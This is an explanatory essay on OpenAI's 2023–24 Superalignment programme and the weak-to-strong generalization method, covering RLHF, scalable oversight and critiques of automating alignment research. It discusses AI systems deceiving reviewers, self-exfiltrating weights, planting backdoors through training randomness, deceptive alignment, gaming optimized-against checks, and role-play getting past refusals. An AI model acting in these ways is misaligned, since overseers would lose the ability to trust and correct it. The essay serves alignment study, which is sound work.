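# Weak-to-strong generalization in OpenAI's Superalignment plan to automate alignment research

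## Supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors, and the idea of automating alignment research

Superalignment was an OpenAI research programme that ran from July 2023 to May 2024. Its goal was to get AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend, which is the hard case of the alignment problem. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, align it, and give it the rest of the work, because they did not expect to solve the problem by hand. Weak-to-strong generalization, which the team published in December 2023, was a candidate method for aligning that first system. The method is to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and see whether it ends up better than the weaker model.

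OpenAI's Superalignment plan and the weak-to-strong method both respond to a weakness in how language models are usually trained to be aligned. Understanding that weakness requires a rough knowledge of how the training works.

### From predicting text to following instructions

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model has learned a lot about the world, but it is a text predictor. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions, and that models trained only to predict often make up facts or ignore what the user asked.

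Finetuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples that somebody has chosen for a purpose. Ouyang and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, used it to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers finetuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. On these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which predicts how much the contractors would like the answer.
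3. The model then answered some 31,000 prompts with no human looking on. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model towards whatever scored higher.

Steps 2 and 3 are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that this training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Such a small amount of training probably taught the model little about the world. It mostly got the model to use what it had already learned in pretraining, which researchers call elicitation. Much of the later Superalignment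 work depends on elicitation.

The reward model is the part to keep in mind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had brought the technique to modern neural networks, with simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train behaviours that a person can recognize but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the total reward that the reward model predicts for each clip. The researchers assumed that a person prefers the first clip with probability

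$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two options have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses either one is 50%. If one leads by a point, the probability that a person chooses it is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person clicks at random. Random mistakes are harmless in the long run because they favor no particular answer and average out over more comparisons.

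### When nobody can check the answer

Other mistakes are systematic. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the Superalignment team's December paper, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could tell whether the program does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

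No contractor can write a program like that as a demonstration, so the imitation step drops out, but the ranking and reinforcement learning still run. A contractor asked to rank two such programs will pick the one that looks tidier or comes with the more reassuring explanation. The reward model then learns to predict what looks good to someone who can't tell which program is better, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce it. A program with a flaw that every reviewer misses scores as well as a sound one, and collecting ten times as many comparisons doesn't help because the reviewers all miss the same flaw. OpenAI warned in a 2022 statement that stronger models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear, but added that people were still fairly good at judging the outputs of models at the time.

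The volume of automated research would make it harder to supervise. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later co-led the Superalignment team, said in an interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), that if AI systems do the research of millions of human equivalents, people can't look at all of it and will miss important bugs in what they do look at. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to the quantity of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

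### Better supervision, or reliance on generalization

One response, called scalable oversight, is to improve the supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. Leike uses the term for a portfolio of techniques in which AI helps people evaluate difficult work. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The hope is that the judge can follow an explanation of a flaw from one system, even if the judge could never have found the flaw alone.

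OpenAI's main approach in 2022 was recursive reward modeling. It starts by using ordinary RLHF to train an assistant on a task that people can judge unaided. A person working with that assistant can judge somewhat harder work, their joint judgments train the next model, and the process repeats on harder tasks. Book summaries are the simplest case. Someone who hasn't read the book can't say whether a summary is faithful, but can judge it much better with a model's summaries of the chapters.

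Early evidence suggested that this kind of help works. OpenAI trained a model to criticize its own summaries, and people who saw the critiques found 50% more flaws, even in summaries that other people had written to be wrong but plausible. Bowman and colleagues chose tasks on which experts succeed but laypeople and the model fail, so that experts could check the results. Participants who discussed the questions with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had done unaided.

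These results are encouraging, but they are quite far from the million-line program. Summaries aren't hard for people to judge, and Leike wondered whether the critiques had helped so much because the labelers weren't being very careful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in other studies of people working with AI, the benefit depended heavily on the task. According to *Comprehension Audits*, nobody has documented a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

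The alternative is to accept that people will supervise only part of what a system does, and to ask how it behaves on the rest. This question is easy to answer if people can check a random 1% of everything the system produces. The other 99% comes from the same mix of tasks, so the sample is a fair guide to it (statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). But the million-line program can never be in the sample, because people can't check it. They check the easy tasks, and the system has to apply what it learned from those to hard ones.

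Models sometimes generalize from their training as intended. OpenAI finetuned InstructGPT almost entirely on English, yet it also followed instructions in other languages, though Leike recalled that when asked in German for a summary, it might write one in English. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with crimes, but users got that help by asking it to play a role. Leike said he didn't know why instruction-following had generalized to other languages when refusal hadn't generalized to role-play, and he didn't think anyone knew.

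Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) advises trying hard to avoid relying on generalization beyond the i.i.d. case. Once people stop evaluating what a system does, he wrote, they are "flying blind" and may discover far too late that generalization has failed. By July 2023, he had begun asking what would follow if researchers understood generalization well enough to say something about it in advance. A group under Collin Burns had started to study this, and its work produced weak-to-strong generalization.

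### Handing the research to AI

Neither response was a solution for systems far beyond human ability. In its 2022 statement, OpenAI conceded that no known method would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one would probably be very difficult. OpenAI proposed using AI to search for such a method.

Leike had set this out in March 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In software, a minimal viable product is the simplest version that is already useful. Leike's version was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He argued that a once-and-for-all solution may be beyond what people can work out, in which case attacking the whole problem directly would waste effort. The field also had more good ideas than researchers to pursue them. Automation would let an organization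 turn computing power, and so money, into progress on alignment. A machine could also try many things at once, and Leike asked readers to imagine the best of a hundred, or even a million, alignment ideas from a future language model.

OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy in August 2022, in a statement by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The plan had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. The AI systems would gradually take over the work until they were conceiving and carrying out new alignment methods themselves, and human researchers would move from producing research to reviewing it. This division of labour assumes that good alignment research is much easier to recognize than to produce, which other researchers had disputed as soon as Leike's March post appeared. OpenAI said that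 the models of 2022 weren't capable enough to start and that it did not know when later ones would be.

According to the statement, such a system should be easier to align than other AI of similar ability because it needs human-level skill only in the fields that bear on alignment research. Language models seemed well suited to this because, after pretraining alone, they have a lot of knowledge about human values and are not agents with their own goals.

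Leike's December post adds detail:

- The system doesn't have to volunteer every flaw it knows of in a proposal, so long as people have some other way to find them.
- It can work without an internet connection, without persistent memory and without goals that stretch over months.
- Developers could deliberately damage its knowledge of subjects it has no need for, biology for example.
- It can be slow and expensive. A chatbot that loses quality to safety measures loses customers, but a research system inside a company has no market to compete in.

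He did not think the system would be safe just because it was narrow. Its output would shape the next generation of AI, and he said an AI could use that influence to try to gain power over people, so its research would need closer scrutiny than most.

He also conceded that day-to-day alignment research is mostly ordinary machine learning work, such as writing code, training models and looking at plots, so a system that automates it can also automate the work of making AI more capable. Leike replied that companies would automate machine learning research anyway, as soon as they could. Once they had, he argued, they could shift effort to alignment by reassigning processors, which is easier than persuading people to drop what they are excited about. The reply is sound but incomplete, because the outcome would still depend on whether the people who control the processors assign them to alignment.

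In December 2014, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, had already described a version of the idea that one generation of AI could help align the next. In this process, called bootstrapping, a weak overseer who thinks for a long time can supervise an agent slightly smarter than itself, that agent can help supervise a slightly smarter one, and so on until technology, rather than the overseer, limits how smart the agents can be. Christiano's scheme strengthens the overseer at each step, while Leike's also requires each system to invent better methods for aligning its successor.

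An early failure in any such chain can spoil everything after it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates this risk for chains of pure oversight, in which each model, once overseen, oversees the next. It fits a model to four games between overseers and stronger opponents and sets the gap in general ability at 400 Elo points, which in chess means that the stronger player takes about ten points out of eleven. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, and it fell further against stronger systems. Games are a crude stand-in for research, and the calculation leaves out any improvement in method along the way, which Leike was counting on.

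Someone also has to align the first system in the chain. OpenAI lists among the plan's limitations that the least capable model able to help with alignment research may already be too dangerous to use unless it is properly aligned, in which case AI systems would give little help. Researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long pessimistic about alignment, held roughly this view. They argued that good alignment research takes a general ability to plan towards goals, and that systems with this ability are what people need protection from. Leike answered that much weaker systems could clearly be useful, and that experiments would show it. His example was a theorem prover, whose proofs a simple program can check. This example favours his case, because most alignment research doesn't come with a proof checker. People would have to judge the first automated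 researcher's work themselves, which raises the same problem as judging the million-line program.

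## The Superalignment plan of July 2023

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment to pursue this idea. Its joint leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its cofounders. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people.

The two leaders wrote in OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They admitted that they had no way to control such a system and that RLHF wouldn't scale to it. Their immediate goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which they would run on vast amounts of compute and use to align stronger systems step by step.

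OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured so far. Leike explained on Filan's podcast AXRP why the plan needed so much. The team had about 20 people, and he doubted it would grow beyond a hundred. Nearly all the growth would come from copies of the AI researcher, and adding copies only takes more processors.

Leike also worked backwards from the deadline in mid-2027. After two years, the team would want to know which techniques could align the automated researcher. After three, it would want the researcher mostly finished, leaving a year to align superintelligence itself. The schedule assumed that capable enough models would exist by then. The team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it wasn't smart enough to be much use. If later models were no better, the project would take longer, but Leike thought the problem would also be less urgent.

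In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI warned that assumptions other than humans' ability to supervise AI could also fail. Models might stop generalizing favourably once people use them, or might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. Another footnote counts the problem as solved only if the team also convinces the machine learning and safety communities that it is solved. Leike told Filan that people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe, and that a team inside OpenAI was badly placed to audit OpenAI. He worried most about a situation where a system is probably aligned but a few experts still doubt it, and each week of delay costs the company, say, a billion dollars.

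### What "roughly human-level" meant

Leike expected the automated researcher to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Language models were already far better than people at translation and recalling facts, and much worse at arithmetic. He therefore pictured handing over one type of task at a time while people moved to whatever was left. He wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. If people do only one task in a hundred, the same staff can get through about a hundred times as much research, as long as the remaining tasks don't grow.

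Ordinary machine learning work would probably be automated first, because Leike expected the field to do this anyway. The team's own job was to automate the work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would improve scalable oversight or what to do after finishing a paper. Leike acknowledged that alignment researchers disagree about these decisions, so it is unclear whose judgment the system should learn from.

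Filan doubted that a system could do nearly all of this without long-term goals of its own. Leike answered that people could break the research into small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, and rate each suggestion immediately instead of waiting years for the outcome. A general recipe would then string the tasks together. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike replied that people could put the wider aim in the prompt without training the system to pursue a four-year goal. The distinction is real, but it makes the plan depend on people recognizing good research directions.

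Aiming for a "human-level" system was also meant to limit the danger. Leike was worried about a system that can lie coherently or is good at self-exfiltration, not one that knows a lot of facts. Self-exfiltration means getting a copy of its own parameters out of the company, which it might do by breaking the security or persuading an engineer to help. The team would measure these skills and compare them with the system's usefulness for alignment research. Leike called it an empirical question whether the dangerous skills or the usefulness would come first.

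As in Leike's earlier scheme, the first automated researcher would work on aligning its successor rather than superintelligence. Leike thought the eventual solution for superintelligence would look very different from current methods and hoped it might include some formal verification.

### Training, validation and stress tests

OpenAI divided the technical work into a training method, ways to validate the resulting model, and a stress test of the whole pipeline.

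The training method combines scalable oversight with the research on generalization that later produced weak-to-strong generalization. The simplest oversight tool is a critique model, like the one OpenAI had trained to criticize summaries. To test whether critiques help, researchers can plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a piece of work, show each reviewer either the original or the flawed copy at random, and compare how many planted flaws reviewers catch with and without critiques. Leike liked that this test works on arbitrarily hard tasks, because researchers only have to know that the flawed copy is worse, not what the right answer is.

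The same pairs can reveal whether a model's critiques leave out flaws it can detect. Researchers finetune one copy of the model as a discriminator, which tells sound work from flawed work, and ask another copy to write critiques. If the discriminator catches many flaws that the critiques leave out, the model has information that isn't reaching the reviewer. Leike calls this difference the discriminator-critique gap. He argued that finetuning should be able to extract the information if it is there. If a single neuron carried it, which is unrealistic, about 30 well-chosen examples would be enough to find that neuron among a billion, because each can rule out half of the candidates. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike reported that the gap OpenAI had measured was surprisingly small, but it worried him that the gap didn't shrink as models grew.

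Filan raised the possibility that reviewers might reward critiques that only sound good, then rely on those critiques to train the next model, so that each round would look like progress. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to figure out. He proposed measuring it by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the oversight caught it.

Even good training can't show whether a system is trying to help or only pretending to. Leike therefore wanted to validate the system with methods that had played no part in training, so that nobody had selected it for passing them. OpenAI planned to automate both the search for problematic behaviour, as part of its work on robustness, and the search for problems inside the network, which it called automated interpretability. In an early attempt at automated interpretability, OpenAI showed GPT-4 what activated each neuron in the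 much smaller GPT-2 and had it write an explanation, which language models then scored. Most of the explanations weren't very good, partly because single neurons rarely stand for single concepts. Leike thought alignment might be solvable without interpretability, but that it would be crazy not to try interpretability when researchers can measure every neuron exactly. He would be impressed if it revealed something unknown about a reward model the size of GPT-4.

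He also suggested using the two training methods to check each other. The team could train one automated researcher through scalable oversight and another through generalization, then look for important differences in their answers.

Validation methods become less reliable with use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), a long critique by a blogger who follows AI closely, argues that developers who keep removing the problems their tools find end up selecting for problems their tools miss. A commenter on the essay, evidently Leike, accepted the risk but said that it depends on how much the developers learn from the tools. If they submit one model a week and hear only whether it passed, they learn at most one bit of information a week about how to get past the test. If they train a new model every day and keep whatever settings the interpretability team seems to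 like, they learn far more. A company can therefore keep its tests useful by limiting their use, but it has to do so even when it may be in a hurry to release something.

For the stress test, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check that the pipeline catches them. Leike wanted to give these models harmless secret goals, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. The researchers wanted to know how much help a model needs before it can lie consistently enough to pass every check, and they wouldn't try to repair the models.

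Mowshowitz replied that the misalignment to worry about is the kind nobody thought to train, in a system smarter than its testers. So if the pipeline misses a model trained to deceive in the stress test, it doesn't work, but even if it catches that model, it may still miss one that deceives in a different way.

### Would the first system already be too dangerous?

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, told Reuters that the first human-level system could run amok before anyone got it to work on safety. He thought developers had to solve alignment before building it. Leike answered that alignment isn't all or nothing, and that aligning a roughly human-level system well enough to do this research is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was no more than human-level.

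A reply under Mowshowitz's essay argues that language models have moved through the human range fairly slowly as they have grown, with GPT-4 at about the level of a well-read undergraduate, so researchers can follow the trend and be ready as soon as models become useful. This is some evidence for a window in which models are useful and still manageable, but it doesn't show how long the window would last. A system with uneven skills might also become a good liar before it becomes a good alignment researcher.

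Paul Christiano gave the plan qualified support in comments that Mowshowitz quotes. He found it very plausible that AI systems could do huge amounts of research before they posed a significant risk of taking over, though he expected the risk to become large eventually. He agreed with many of Leike's claims but thought Leike was counting some unsurprising successes as good news and leaving out what hadn't worked well yet.

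Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, asked why OpenAI wanted an automated alignment researcher. Building one seemed to her basically the same as building artificial general intelligence, and she thought the team could work directly on the three technical parts instead. According to the reply under Mowshowitz's essay, the team's job was to have alignment methods ready for the first system that could do machine learning research, not to teach AI to do that research, which would happen without the team. This is a fair defence of the team but a weaker one of OpenAI, which was also building the more capable models.

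The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called on OpenAI to make a binding commitment to abandon research on more capable AI if the team hadn't solved alignment in four years. The Information published a piece titled *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Leike told Filan only that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal, and that the next step would depend on the state of the world.

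Mowshowitz also compared the plan to a game of telephone, in which each AI aligns the next and passes on its own flaws. The reply points out that this comparison doesn't fit the case where an AI invents a better training technique and people use it on the next model. People are still doing the aligning, and they can even retrain the first model the same way. The reply's analogy is the first compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers avoided circularity by writing a minimal compiler by hand and using it to build better ones.

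The compiler analogy answers the charge of circularity, but programmers can test a compiler by running what it produces. If people can't tell whether the AI's new technique is sound, they may adopt a flawed one, and the flaw will pass to the next model.

### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Four months before the announcement, johnswentworth (2023) argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that people would be bad at judging alignment research done by an AI. He compared them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. The expert can't get the client to understand why this is impossible. People who hand alignment research to an AI similarly wouldn't know what to ask for, and they might accept something that only looked right.

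OpenAI had already seen a mild version of this. Leike told Filan about preliminary experiments in which people who couldn't program used an AI assistant to look for problems in code, but didn't even know how to ask the right questions. He concluded that reviewers need some knowledge of the subject, however good their assistant is.

Leike's general answer was that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Most computer scientists believe that many mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. He acknowledged exceptions, such as that writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he raised such exceptions again but claimed that the principle holds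 for academic research, including alignment research.

He added that if it didn't hold, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the rest. This is a good point, but the two cases are less alike than it implies, because human researchers mostly make honest mistakes, while training an AI on reviewers' approval selects for whatever convinces the reviewers.

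Leike's most concrete evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that had separate committees judge the same papers. He estimated that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other. For papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, he put agreement on acceptance at 94%.

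Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance, because most papers get rejected. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of them. Two committees that chose at random would both accept 6.25% of papers and both reject 56.25%, so they would agree on 62.5%. If they agree on 77%, they disagree on 23%, and each accepts 11.5% of all papers while the other rejects them. This leaves 13.5% that both accept, so a paper accepted by one committee would have a 54% chance of being accepted by the other. That is a lot better than the 25% expected by chance, but it is a weak basis for deciding which alignment method to trust.

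Mowshowitz made the related point that whenever two committees disagree, one of them is wrong, so at least 11.5% of the decisions are mistakes (he rounds this to one in eight). He also objected to comparing hours, because most of the work on a paper isn't the hard thinking. Painting a house takes 20 hours and judging the colour takes 20 seconds, but this doesn't show that colours are easier to judge than to choose. This objection matters less for the plan, which would also save researchers the work that isn't hard thinking.

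If 12 hours of review cover 1,000 hours of research, people who only reviewed could keep up with about 83 times their own output. To get the thousandfold increase that Leike hoped for, AI would have to do most of the reviewing too.

The NeurIPS comparison also leaves out deception. Authors want their papers accepted, but they rarely sabotage their code. Leike raised this problem himself in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code. Reviewers also can't test code that might be dangerous to run, and he conceded that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw, which would make evaluation harder than generation. Mowshowitz argued that such cases matter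 most even if they are rare, because a deceptive system would cause trouble in the 1% of the work that is hard to check.

A critic of Leike's March 2022 post illustrated the worry with numbers. Suppose that $2^{200}$ possible proposals look promising to a reviewer but only $2^{100}$ would work. A system that picks a promising proposal at random will be right once in $2^{100}$ tries, and training it harder on the reviewer's approval won't help, because the bad proposals already get approved. Someone replied that the same count applies to proposals written by people, and it would be odd to conclude that almost all persuasive human research is worthless. The reply is right that counting alone can't settle the matter, because people don't pick persuasive texts at random and are usually trying to find out what is true. The risk depends on whether the AI's way of producing proposals also favours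 true ones, which a reviewer can't tell from the finished proposal.

Reviewers could learn more by trying a proposal out, but Christiano pointed out that judging a system by results gives it a reason to take control of whatever measures them. If people instead approve only what they can understand on paper, they lose much of the benefit of a system that knows things they don't. He thought neither problem was severe yet and expected developers to mix the two approaches as evidence came in.

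Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, later proposed a way to avoid some of the difficulty in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He recommends starting with alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results to help automate the more conceptual work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* notes that other sciences face similar evaluation problems, so companies have commercial reasons to work on them. It adds that mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and that the solutions could come too late for alignment.

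Leike told Filan that he gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% the year before. Traders on a play-money prediction market put the team's chance of success at 15%, but they were betting on success within four years. Leike based his estimate largely on how well alignment had gone with models that people could still supervise. Later, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he described the field as still working "on easy mode", because its models weren't really superhuman yet.

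## What weak-to-strong generalization was supposed to contribute to the plan

In its July announcement, OpenAI said it wanted to understand and control how models generalize human oversight to tasks that people can't supervise. The December paper by Burns and colleagues turned this aim into an experimental method, and an appendix explains where the method belongs in the plan. The appendix restates the plan in four steps:

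1. Once a model is capable enough to automate machine learning research, and alignment research in particular, make it the target: align it well enough to do that research safely and productively.
2. Align it with the most scalable techniques available.
3. Validate the result with the best evaluation tools available, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) and interpretability.
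4. Give the model a large amount of compute and have it work out how to align vastly smarter systems, then repeat from there.

Weak-to-strong generalization was one of several candidate methods for step 2 of the plan. Others included scalable oversight and RLHF, but OpenAI's researchers thought RLHF alone was unlikely to be enough. The first model able to automate alignment research would probably be superhuman in some important respects, and people couldn't reliably rate its work in those respects.

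This is a harder target than the one OpenAI announced in July. Leike had wanted a "roughly human-level" system partly because it would be less dangerous. By December the team expected even the first automated researcher to outperform its supervisors in some areas, and they needed a training method that would still work in those areas.

### Eliciting what the model already knows

The central argument for weak-to-strong generalization is that a supervisor doesn't have to know a subject to train a model in it, because the model has already learned the subject in pretraining. The supervisor only has to elicit this knowledge. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision" reasons that if a model can write complicated code, it should also know whether that code does what the user asked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a coauthor of the paper, wrote that superhuman systems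 should "know" if they are acting safely. In a February 2024 talk with his coauthor Pavel Izmailov, Burns applied the same reasoning to lying: a model that is actively deceiving someone should know that its statement is false, so training only has to get it to say so.

Leike's idealized example of a single neuron helps to explain why poor labels might be good enough. If one neuron in a billion carried the answer, about 30 correct and well-chosen labels could identify it. Now suppose that a random fifth of the labels are wrong. Each label then carries about 0.28 bits of information instead of one, because

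$$1 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.28,$$

and the theoretical minimum rises from 30 labels to about 108. Random errors therefore make elicitation more expensive but don't prevent it. Systematic errors are worse. If reviewers always miss the same kind of flaw, another neuron may match their labels better than the one that carries the truth, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong neuron look better.

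The basic training objective has the same problem, since it trains the strong student to predict the weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included. Izmailov pointed out that with infinite data and time the student would just copy the supervisor. The hope is that in a short round of finetuning, the student will settle on a concept it already has before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues suggest some signs of the right generalization that people could look for without knowing the correct answers. The student should disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong. Finetuning should need to change the model only a little to bring out the concept. The student's answers should also be logically consistent with each other, and they should stay consistent when the same question is worded differently.

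At the February talk, an audience member objected that a human teacher would eventually have nothing left to offer a much stronger student. Izmailov replied that the human's role is instead to extract an understanding the model already has, for example of harmful code. He conceded that human feedback might leave some ambiguity about what counts as harmful, but he hoped that some concepts are clear-cut enough for the model to identify from imperfect labels.

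Another audience member thought the plan was to align a small model and have it pass its good properties on to a larger one. Burns said he instead thought of the small models as stand-ins for people in the experiments. In the real application, people would be the weak supervisors, because he expected them to do the job better than small models would.

### From labels on code to an automated researcher

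The appendix lists four things that people might want to elicit from a superhuman model:

- Safety: does a given behaviour put human lives or well-being at risk in important ways?
- Honesty: is a given statement true or false?
- Instruction following: does a given behaviour faithfully follow the user's instruction?
- Code security: does a given program have serious vulnerabilities or backdoors, and is it safe to run?

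Burns thought some of these concepts could be enough for alignment on their own. For example, if people can elicit all of a model's knowledge about whether statements are true, they can ask it about the other concepts. He left the question of which concept is easiest to elicit to experiments. Ideally, according to the appendix, developers would elicit several related concepts and check that the answers agree.

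Suppose, for example, that code security reviewers label 10,000 programs as safe or unsafe and get 85% of them right. The team finetunes a base model on these labels to classify programs. The model could learn to identify programs that are safe, which would match 8,500 of the labels, or programs that reviewers call safe, which would match all 10,000. The team wants the first rule even though the second fits the data better. If the elicitation argument is right, the base model already has a good idea of what makes code safe, and brief training brings that out before the model learns the reviewers' systematic mistakes.

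The team then has to find out which rule the classifier learned, without correct labels for code that nobody understands. An audience member raised this problem when Burns previewed the paper in December 2023. Burns called it an excellent question without an obvious answer. He said one possibility is to measure how many different generalizations fit the labels. If several fit and they make very different predictions, people probably shouldn't trust any of them. For the code classifier, the team could train many versions on the same labels and compare their verdicts on the hardest programs. Disagreement would be a clear warning, but agreement would be less informative because every version might have learned to predict what the reviewers would say.

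The appendix describes two ways to use a classifier that passes. In the better case, the classifier is robust enough to serve as a reward model. The team uses reinforcement learning to train another copy of the base model to do alignment research. The classifier scores each program this copy writes, perhaps alongside similar classifiers for honesty and instruction following, and the training rewards high scores. The result is an automated researcher that has learned to write safe code even where no person could have checked it. This researcher then goes to validation in step 3.

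If the classifier isn't robust enough to train other models against, the team can still use it as an oracle by asking it questions by hand. They might ask whether a particular program is safe before running it, or use its answers to develop a better alignment method. Burns also mentioned an intermediate use, in which a superhuman safety classifier monitors a finished system and catches unsafe behaviour as it happens.

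### Six assumptions

Burns and colleagues list six assumptions behind a plan of this kind, in addition to the differences between their experiments and the real problem. They don't claim the assumptions are true by default, and they say researchers should test them, work to make them true, or prepare for them to be false.

They first assume that base models aren't deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model has goals of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later. They expect base models to be highly intelligent but without long-term goals, which would make them a safe source of superhuman abilities for building an aligned model. Wheaton supports this view in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, arguing that pretraining is unlikely to produce long-term goals. A model would need such goals to deceive its trainers in this way, along with an understanding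 of what the trainers want and awareness that it is in training.

If the assumption is false, the classifier could give honest verdicts on every program that reviewers can check and false ones on the rest, and no amount of labelling would reveal it. In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that the method works on a model that is scheming against its developers, but doesn't consider this fatal. The post describes a test in which one team produces copies of the model that try to undermine a training method, and another team has to get good results from those copies. This test is probably too strict for weak-to-strong methods that examine the model's internals, because the first team has to be free to tamper with those internals, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do.

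The assumption also covers only base models. If a future model gets its research ability from long reinforcement learning on research tasks, its base model may be safe but not capable enough to be worth eliciting research from, and that training may also give the finished model goals.

The next assumption is that the elicited concepts will stay accurate when a model is optimized against them, or that the plan won't require this. Suppose the code classifier passes one unsafe program in a thousand. Someone who uses it to check a single unsafe program will almost always get a warning. But if the automated researcher tries a million unsafe programs during its training, about a thousand will pass, and reinforcement learning will push it towards writing more like them. The December experiments measured the accuracy of reward models but didn't train anything against them. Leike acknowledged this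 gap in his companion post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023), although many of his proposals depend on such a reward model. The team can avoid most of this danger by only querying the classifier and not training against it, but then it needs another way to train the researcher.

The plan also assumes that the concepts people care about will be natural to a superhuman model. Its concept of honesty, for example, should extend to hard cases in the way people would want if they understood everything the model understands, and finetuning should be able to bring that concept out. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates what happens if this assumption is false. Training a model on questions that people can answer does not favor telling the truth over telling people what they believe. In the essay's example, a person asks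 such a model for an important superintelligent insight, and the model answers that all problems are caused by the person's outgroup.

The essay introduces Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a research problem from Christiano's Alignment Research Center that requires a method that works even under worst-case assumptions. Burns and colleagues instead want to find out how real networks generalize, and hope the networks do better than the worst case. Burns also suggested aiming for narrower concepts and focusing on clear cases, such as code that is obviously dangerous or obviously safe. Using clear cases makes the labels more reliable, but it doesn't show which concept the model will apply to code that people can't understand, and experiments can settle that only where someone knows the right answer.

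The plan also assumes a gradual takeoff, in which somewhat superhuman models exist for long enough to finish the alignment work before AI begins to improve itself rapidly or does catastrophic damage. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a response to OpenAI's earlier plan for AI research assistants, doubts that this period will be long. It predicts that AI will be able to help with fields that still lack an agreed framework, such as alignment, only shortly before it becomes superhuman.

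Running more copies of the automated researcher would help in a short window, but people still have to validate the model before handing over the work, and extra compute won't speed up validation nearly as much. If the window is a few months, validation may take up most of it.

### How large a gap the method has to cover

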